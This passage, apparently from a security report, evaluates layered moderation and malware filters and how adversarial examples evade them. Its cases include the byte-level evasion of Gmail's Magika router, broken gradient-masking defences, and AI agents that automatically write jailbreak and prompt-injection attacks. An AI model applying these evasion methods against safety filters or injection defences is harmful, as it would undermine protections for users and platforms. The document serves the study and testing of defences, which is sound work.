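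Facebook also gives attackers little feedback. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. The layers share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit even if Facebook doesn't block it. A separate step then chooses the response, which might be to remove the post, ban the account, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times. This would make the query attacks described earlier much harder to run, because they need a quick answer that depends only on the picture.

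Apruzzese and colleagues explain how the system works but don't say what share of spam each layer stops, so readers can't tell from their account how much protection the extra layers add.

### Multiplying the pass rates

Suppose a platform has three layers, and 10% of prohibited items get past each one. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A spammer who sends 10,000 items gets about 10 through. But if the same edit fools all three layers on the same items, the share is still 10%, and 1,000 get through.

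The general formula is

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where P(B | A) is the share of items that get past layer B among those that have already passed layer A. If items that pass the first layer have a 50% chance at the second, and those that pass both have an 80% chance at the third, the total is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4%. That is 40 times the figure for independent layers.

Layers are closer to independent when they use different evidence. Turning a picture into a negative doesn't change the age of the account that posts it. Three image classifiers all examine the same pixels, and models trained on similar photographs often share weaknesses. Matching against known material may also fail together with the classifier. If the platform compares exact digital fingerprints, any edit that fools the classifier also changes the file's fingerprint and prevents a match. Looser fingerprints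 can still match after small edits.

Attackers also differ in skill, so even layers that otherwise have nothing in common tend to fail on the same items. Someone who acquires an old account and posts slowly is probably more likely to have tested the picture too. Capable attackers then account for an unusually large share of the items that get past the early layers, so multiplying the layers' average pass rates underestimates how many items get through.

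Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2020 malware contest. The winning defence, by Quiring and colleagues, combined matching against known malware, machine learning and a layer designed to counter attackers who probe the detector repeatedly. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers, Ceschin and colleagues, got all 50 of their samples past it and every other detector by hiding one program inside another, a simple and well-known method.

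Extra layers can also block more legitimate items. If each of three independent layers wrongly blocks 1% of them, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If all three make their mistakes on the same legitimate items, the figure stays at 1%. Using different kinds of evidence improves security but can therefore increase false alarms, unless the platform makes each layer more lenient or blocks an item only when several layers agree.

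### When one model decides what the next one sees

The multiplication above assumes that every item must pass every layer. To save money, some platforms instead use a cheap model to choose which items an expensive model will examine. An attacker then succeeds by fooling either one. If the cheap model misses 10% of prohibited items and the expensive model misses 10% of those it receives, the system misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, nearly twice the miss rate of either model alone.

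*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at TikTok. The first stage compares each new video with a collection of representative high-risk videos and excludes 97.5% of the traffic from further review. A large model that processes both images and text judges the rest. This costs 1.5% as much as running the large model on every video. In live tests, the system acted on 41% more videos, and a larger share of its actions were correct.

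TikTok's first stage, which uses little compute, thus made it practical to run a better model. But a harmful video that doesn't resemble anything in the collection never reaches that model, a risk Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their offline accuracy tests used only videos that the first stage had already selected, so the results don't measure how many harmful videos it missed.

*When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) reports a similar weakness in chains of language models, where attackers with no access to the models' internals could manipulate the decision to consult a stronger model.

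### How researchers misrouted malware in Gmail

Nasr and colleagues exploited this kind of dependence in their study of Gmail, described earlier. Running the most advanced malware scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail starts with a fast check for known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. The scanner for Windows programs may well miss a malicious PDF sent to it by mistake.

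Gmail's tools for identifying file types included Magika, a neural network that Google had developed and published. According to Google, Magika improved accuracy by 12% over the earlier rules and allowed specialised AI scanners to examine 11% more files. It improved Gmail's defences against ordinary malware, but its developers had warned that they hadn't designed it to resist adversarial examples.

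Gmail ran Magika with the same weights as the public version, so the researchers could compute gradients on their own copy without querying Gmail. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and most file formats include some bytes that don't affect what the file does. The attack used gradients to find which of those bytes most influenced the model's output, tested possible replacements, kept the best one, and repeated this over many gradient steps.

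The researchers altered files in seven common formats without breaking them. For every format, changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, misled it in 90% of cases. With more changes, the attack always succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues then tested the full pipeline, with permission from the Gmail team. They altered a malicious PDF and sent it to an account they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. They had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't already detect, and they also had to disguise it from Gmail's simpler rules for identifying files. This extra disguise could prevent some recipients' computers from recognising the file, making the attack less useful to a criminal.

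The 90% success rate therefore applies only to the router. The evidence for the whole pipeline is a single delivered file, which shows that fooling one model can defeat a layered system, but not how often the attack would work against Gmail as a whole.

Gradients were worth computing because the deployed weights were public. An attacker normally has to build a surrogate model and hope that the attack transfers, but here the attacker could download the target. The alternative, hiding the malware's behaviour from a scanner designed to find it, takes considerable expertise. Nasr and colleagues note that an attacker might also find suitable changes by trial and error, without gradients. Access to the weights would help there too, since the attacker could run every trial on their own computer.

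### A private model for Gmail

The simplest remedy was for Gmail to use a different model from the published one. Nasr and colleagues tested this by retraining the same design from a different random start. An attack that was built on one surrogate model and changed at most 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the actual weights. But an attacker could regain most of that difference by training several surrogates and choosing changes that fooled all of them.

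Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with more elaborate variants. They changed the private model's architecture and, in another test, hid which parts of each file it read. These changes made transfer harder at first, but against the hidden choice of file parts, attackers who trained up to 4,096 surrogates raised their success rate above 90%. The researchers also tried training the public model so that its gradients would differ from the private model's, but attackers could again compensate by training more surrogates. The researchers rejected adversarial training, which made the model less accurate on ordinary files.

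The design Google finally deployed scrambles the bytes of each file with a secret key before the model processes them. The scrambling uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten. Google trains the private model on bytes scrambled with the same key, so the model can still learn to recognise file types. An attacker without the key can train surrogates only on bytes scrambled in other ways, and changes that mislead those surrogates are much less likely to mislead Gmail's model. More rounds hide the patterns in a file more thoroughly, but they made the model much less accurate.

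Nasr and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who knew the method and had trained 512 surrogate models with different keys. Changing 50 bytes fooled the private model in only 20% of cases.

The fall from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 reflects both the scrambling and the attacker's loss of access to the deployed weights in the second test. Retraining alone had already weakened the attack, but the scrambling was decisive against an attacker able to use hundreds of surrogates.

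The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody looks at these bytes, and most common formats have room for more than 1,000 such changes. Even random changes can fool the defended model if there are enough of them. The increase in computing is a better measure, since the attacker now has to train hundreds of models instead of downloading one. An attacker who could query the deployed model extensively, or who stole its weights and key, would do better than 20%.

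The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file for Google. Training and maintaining a separate model and protecting the key probably take more work. Outside researchers also can no longer examine the deployed version, which is how they found this weakness.

Defences that depend on secrecy have a poor record in this field. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and broke seven of them. Those seven obstructed the usual gradient calculations without removing the underlying weakness. Google's defence also leaves the weakness in place, but its method is public and only the key and the weights have to stay secret. The reviewers of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper drew a similar distinction when they asked about defences against attackers with limited knowledge. They accepted the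 assumption that an attacker can only send queries, but objected to defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing.

### What the defences cost each side

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a company should compare the cost of a defence with the likelihood of the attack and the damage it would do. An effective defence can therefore still not be worth buying. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* concludes that most defences against gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are expensive and bring little benefit, because such attacks are impractical there.

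Preprocessing can take very little computation when it removes a known edit. For example, Amazon's service passed 44% of flagged pictures after Alecci and colleagues inverted the colours. Inverting a negative restores the original, so a platform could submit both versions of every upload and block a picture if the service flagged either one. This should catch nearly all of those negatives, although Alecci and colleagues didn't test it. The second query would produce some additional false alarms. At the usual $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, it would also cost a platform with 100 million daily uploads an extra $100,000 to $150,000 a day. The platform could reduce that cost by running the second query only on pictures that look like negatives. However, the attacker could switch to a different edit for almost nothing.

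Preprocessing can also introduce a weakness. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers exploited the step that prepares a picture for the model. This step changed what the picture showed, and the model correctly labelled the changed picture.

Limiting accounts can raise an attacker's costs much more than improving the classifier would. In a talk summarised by Facebook (2015), the engineering manager Jonathan Gross said that spammers abandon campaigns that stop making money. Facebook therefore made developer accounts scarce, required extra verification, and tried to detect spam sooner so that each campaign earned less. Gross added that changing the product often works better than using a spam classifier.

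Making accounts scarce can make an attack unprofitable even if the classifier doesn't improve. In the earlier example, each picture had an independent 5% chance of passing, and the platform closed an account at its third flagged picture. On average, each account gets 3 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.16, pictures through, so the attacker uses up more than six accounts per success. If an account costs 50 cents, each success costs over $3, far more than the 18 cents or less that criminals could earn from an infected computer in the market Herley described. However, verification takes staff time and may put off honest users.

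Fast detection has a similar effect because it shortens the time in which an attack earns money. In the public exchange quoted earlier, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite the tool. Berlin offered no measurements. If Berlin is right, an attack with a high success rate in a paper could still be a bad investment for a criminal.

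Sending doubtful cases to a slower model or a person costs much more per item, so it is practical only for a small share of traffic. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes a malware detector that combines the judgements of several AI agents and takes seconds instead of milliseconds. Its designers intend it for the roughly 0.1% of daily traffic that simpler checks can't settle. If a platform with 100 million uploads a day sent the same share to people, they would have 100,000 items to review. At one minute each, that would take more than 200 eight-hour shifts every day.

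An attacker can add to this queue. At $20 an hour, a one-minute review costs about 33 cents, while a script can submit another doubtful picture for a tiny fraction of a cent. Platforms therefore need to apply account limits before uploads reach human reviewers. Reviewers also won't see an altered picture that the classifier confidently labels safe unless the platform sends it to them for another reason, such as a new account or a user's complaint. Reviewing a small random sample of accepted uploads could also reveal a kind of evasion that the automatic checks missed.

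The company that could add a defence doesn't always bear the cost of leaving it out. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a business that buys a malware detector, which then misses a ransomware attack. If the business pays the ransom and the contract protects the developer from liability, the developer loses very little. If the business refuses to pay, the developer may even earn money by helping it recover.

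## Does a low success rate show that a classifier is robust?

A successful attack proves that a classifier has a weakness, while a failed attack shows only that this attack didn't find one. For a given perturbation budget, let V be the share of correctly classified pictures that at least one allowed change would make the classifier get wrong. An attack can find only changes that exist, so its success rate s satisfies

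s ≤ V.

If a single-step attack succeeds on 60% of pictures, V is at least 60%, but if it succeeds on only 5%, V could be anything from 5% to 100%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner likewise note that an attacker needs only one method that gets past a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no method can.

Some defences have a mathematical proof of an upper limit on V, but Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) note in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that these defences have limited uses. For classifiers without such a proof, the tester can only keep trying better attacks.

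### Resistance to one step but not to twenty

Kurakin and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in 2016, when they adversarially trained Inception v3 on ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch of 32 photographs with versions altered by one step toward the current network's least likely category. They also varied the budget at random, because a network trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

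The training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by less than one percentage point, to 77.6%. The table shows the trained network's accuracy under three attacks.

| Attack on the trained network | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step toward the least likely label | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Small steps toward the least likely label | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
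| Small steps away from the correct label | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At 16 levels, a tester who used only the single-step attack would have reported a net loss of about 5% of the network's accuracy. An attack that took 20 small steps toward the least likely label caused a loss of 98%, and running it would have required only 19 more gradients per picture.

An undefended network kept 0.7% accuracy under the same iterative attack, so the training had improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Against small steps away from the correct label, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took much more computation and did not help. They suggested that resisting so many kinds of change might require a much larger network.

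### How an altered picture can reveal its label

A network can also do suspiciously well under attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on examples from the standard fast gradient sign method and found that it classified the altered photographs more accurately than the unaltered ones, an effect they called *label leaking*.

The standard method uses the correct label to compute the change, so the change contains information about the label. In the linear filter described earlier, the attack subtracts one fixed pattern from every unsafe picture and adds the same pattern to every safe one. A model that has learned to recognise the pattern can tell safe pictures from unsafe ones without using anything else in the picture. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories the pattern varies more, but Kurakin and colleagues believe the change made in a single step is still predictable enough for a network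 to learn.

The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, or a single-step attack that didn't need the correct label. They therefore advise against measuring robustness with the standard method, and recommend replacing the correct label with the model's top prediction. They re-examined a 2014 network that had been adversarially trained to recognize handwritten digits. It had leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, and nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leak corrected.

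Accuracy that rises under attack is an obvious sign that the label has leaked. An attack success rate doesn't show this rise, because it counts only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack and leaves out those that the leaked label corrects. A tester should therefore also report accuracy on the whole batch.

### Training that makes the gradient misleading

Label leaking affects only attacks that use the correct label. The attack in Kurakin and colleagues' table didn't use it, so their 73.9% needs another explanation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found one in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Ideally, adversarial training chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise the average of

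max J(θ, x + δ, y),

where the maximum is over every change δ within the budget. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so single-step training uses the loss after one gradient step in its place. A network can then reduce its training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much. Or its loss can become so sharply curved around each picture that the gradient no longer points toward the harmful changes, which are still there.

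Tramèr and colleagues showed that the second had happened to the network from the 2016 study. On an ordinary Inception v3, a single step produced about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack did, but on the trained network it produced only 7%. The trained network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), but it had become a worse guide to where the loss was high.

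Attacks from other networks confirmed this. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of photographs when Tramèr and colleagues altered them with a single step computed from its own gradient, not much more than the 22% or so it gets wrong without any attack. The error rate was 36.3% when they computed the step on an undefended Inception v4 and transferred the photographs. An attacker with full access to the trained network did worse than one with no access to it. For an undefended Inception v3, the network's own gradient was the stronger attack, as is usual, with an error rate of 69.6% compared with 43.8% for transferred photographs.

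This undermined a conclusion of the earlier study. Kurakin and colleagues had found that iterative examples transfer poorly, so they expected a network that resisted single-step attacks to be fairly safe from outsiders. But the network resisted only single steps computed from its own gradient, and an outsider can use a surrogate's gradient instead.

Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by adding training examples made on other, fixed networks, which the network in training can't weaken by distorting its own gradient. One of their networks won the first round of the defence contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, where it faced other entrants' transferred attacks. They also proved a limit on the network's error under future transferred attacks, provided those attacks aren't much stronger on average than the ones used in training. Nobody can check that condition in advance, and the transfer attacks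 described earlier have become much stronger since 2017.

Single-step training can also lead to *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network gains resistance to iterative attacks and then loses nearly all of it within a single pass through the training data. Its accuracy under single-step attacks stays high or even rises, so a developer who tracks only that figure won't notice the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, the 2020 paper cited earlier, found this collapse even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters. The paper traces the collapse to a loss that becomes highly nonlinear near the training pictures, and proposes penalising differences between the network's gradients at nearby points during training. A simpler precaution is to run an iterative attack on a small sample after every pass and keep the last version that resisted it.

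### More examples or more kinds of example?

More training attacks don't help much if nearly all of them are the same. Recent evidence comes from *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment that used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, and one small language model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

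The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. Under the worst of the three, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy on 11. With only 40 tasks, that gap could be due to chance, but the larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four setups they tried. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked, so the extra attacks added little variety. A tester's batch of attacks can be just as repetitive, and a thousand failed attempts at one trick are evidence only about that trick.

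### Published defences that failed better tests

The nine conference defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had already passed stronger tests than a single gradient step. Seven of them depended on making the gradient unusable. Some processed the picture using steps with no useful gradient, some made random changes so the gradient differed each time, and others used chains of calculations so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous.

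The three researchers circumvented six of the seven defences completely, leaving them with 0% to 9% accuracy, and one partially, leaving it with 55%. They stayed within the perturbation budgets that each defence's designers had set. The two defences that didn't depend on unusable gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One of them used iterative examples and still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, so the method that had failed for Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet did help on smaller images.

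Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also list signs that an attack has failed because of its gradient rather than because the model is robust:

- A single step works better than many steps.
- A transferred attack works better than a white-box one, as it did for Tramèr and colleagues.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget doesn't raise it to 100%.

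Reviewers can miss these signs. Sabre, a defence that cleans each picture before an ordinary network classifies it, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of the results were impossible. For example, the Sabre paper reported an accuracy of 92.66% at a budget of 0.5. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that budget is enough to turn every picture the same flat grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. In a test on speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% after a 20-step attack. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it the relevant parts of the paper and a published checklist for such tests.

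The cause was a mistake in the test software, which replaced the defence's real gradient with a much less useful estimate. Carlini corrected one line, and accuracy under attack fell to 0% on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each with a similarly small change. In the second version, the gradient of a new rounding step pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. The last version kept 4% accuracy, less than the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories.

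The original 11% therefore came from a faulty attack. Carlini was able to find the fault because Sabre's code was published. An outsider who sees only the success rate a company reports for its own filter cannot check for such an error.

### Can a standard set of strong attacks settle the question?

Repeated failures like these led researchers to build standard test suites. The best known is AutoAttack, which combines several iterative attacks with one that uses only queries. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes it as an established standard and relies on it. A standard suite makes it harder for a developer to choose a conveniently weak attack, but its estimate of robustness can still be far off.

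Boytsov and colleagues built a classifier that only looked robust. They put a small picture-cleaning network in front of an adversarially trained classifier and trained the new part very lightly. They then combined three such models and chose one at random for every query. On CIFAR-10, the combination had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the best reported results, but only 18.2% under an attack designed for it. The cleaning network had made the gradients misleading, which defeated AutoAttack's iterative attacks, and the random choice disrupted its query-based attack. The cleaning network had no component designed to block gradients, so a developer could build something similar by accident.

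Researchers call an attack *adaptive* if it is designed for a particular defence, but they also use the word for an attack that changes its input after each failure. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". AutoAttack is adaptive only in the second sense, because it revises each picture over many steps but follows the same plan whatever the defence. Carlini criticised Sabre's designers for treating it as if it were adaptive in the first sense.

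Even attacks that only revise their input can succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. *PIPETTE* introduces a way to train AI agents to resist prompt injection, using attacks sorted by technique. According to Help Net Security, ready-made attacks succeeded against the trained agents in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, while attacks that were rewritten over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the tasks. The second test used only 40 tasks, all known to be vulnerable before the training, so the difference isn't entirely due to the rewriting. But a company that published only the first figure would make its agents look safer than they are.

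### What a cheap test is good for

A test that uses only simple edits can't show that no attack works, but a platform may not need to rule out every attack. Suppose 99% of attackers' attempts use simple edits, which pass 10% of the time, and 1% use gradient attacks, which pass 90% of the time. Then 10.8% of all attempts get through. If the platform reduces the pass rate for simple edits to 2% and does nothing about gradient attacks, the total falls to 2.9%. For most platforms that would be a very good result, even though the classifier is as vulnerable to gradient attacks as before.

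This benefit depends on attackers not switching to gradient attacks. If these grew from 1% to 10% of all attempts, the total would return to 10.8%. The evidence on criminals' methods suggests that few have needed to switch so far, but a defence that makes simple edits unprofitable gives them a reason to switch.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a draft from May 2026, applies this reasoning to network intrusion detectors. ElShehaby and Matrawy point out that an intruder lacks the access mentioned earlier and also can't change traffic freely, because measurements of the traffic depend on one another. They ask whether a simpler detector would be robust enough without an explicit defence.

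The researchers tested about 2,200 combinations of network depth, number of input measurements, type of unit and attack settings. Networks with fewer layers were generally harder to fool. The preferred detector had one hidden layer of ReLU units, used 30 measurements and received no adversarial training. When attacks could change each numerical measurement by up to half a standard deviation, the largest change tested, they fooled this detector less than 30% of the time. They fooled deeper ReLU networks that used all 123 measurements more than half the time, even after adversarial training. The smaller detector was also quicker to train and almost as accurate on ordinary traffic.

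The result is useful for anyone who runs such a detector, but it doesn't test the argument about real intruders. ElShehaby and Matrawy say intruders are most likely to make simple, blind changes, yet all their tests used white-box gradient attacks. They regard these as the worst case, so a detector that survives them should do at least as well against weaker attackers. That inference fails if the gradient is misleading, and they suggest that misleading gradients are why ReLU units do better. If they are right, a transferred attack might succeed more often than the white-box one. They may be wrong about the cause, since Inception v3 and ResNet-50 also use ReLU units and a single gradient step easily fools both. Testing transferred and blind changes on the same detectors would help settle this.

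A low success rate for a gradient step is also weak evidence that a classifier will withstand a blurred logo, so a platform that worries about simple edits has to test them.

The single-step test is still useful for finding problems quickly. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (July 2026) uses the fast gradient sign method as its main gradient test because it takes little computation, but notes that it covers only one kind of weakness. The tester can stop and report a problem if that attack succeeds often, but if it fails, the next step is a stronger attack.

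### Have AI agents made tailored attacks cheap?

Tailored attacks have been expensive mainly because people had to design them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that the best way to break most defences for image classifiers was for an expert to write attack code for each one. Running the code took little effort, and it could attack any number of images. If an AI agent can write the code, the main expense largely disappears.

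Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure whether agents can break defended classifiers. They searched more than 600,000 research papers for defences with published code and got 51 implementations running. They added 24 simplified versions from a training course. An agent succeeds if its attack cuts a defended classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

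In the first version, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real research code, breaking 21% of the defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of them, but 75% of the simplified ones. Most of the difficulty was in ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could test, and obtained a gradient for 22. A single-step attack then worked on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library.

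Model fees were small, from $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. At a 13% success rate, $0.51 per attempt comes to about $4 for each defence broken, not counting the cost of the computer that ran the attacks. In the earlier spam example, doubling a 2% pass rate was worth $36 over 10,000 items. A tailored attack that achieved the same improvement for $4 would recover its cost after about 1,100 items.

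In the conference version, published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. A combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. These appear to be the latest published scores; the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores are well over a year old and almost certainly understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. The best single model's score had risen by nine percentage points in four months, and models have improved quickly at programming, which was the main obstacle in the first version.

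*Claudini* (2026) gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex a collection of existing attack programs and a fixed computing budget. Working without human help, the agents designed new white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods at getting language models to ignore their safety rules or obey hidden instructions. They did much worse without the collection, so they were improving on published work. Even so, a defender who tests only with published attacks can no longer assume that an expert would need months to find a better one.

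Low success rates are becoming common for prompt injection, which raises the same question as the early image defences did. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), human-written attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time when transferred to recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The only adaptive attack program that outsiders can rerun also has a very low success rate, even against an older generation of models. Outsiders can't easily find out whether the models have become robust or the available attacks have become outdated, because most researchers withhold their attack programs to prevent misuse.

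The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had the defence's source code and could run the model as often as they liked. A criminal attacking a commercial upload filter usually has neither advantage, but the company that runs the filter has both and can have an agent design an attack on its own system before it publishes a success rate. This would probably cost less than an hour of an expert's time.
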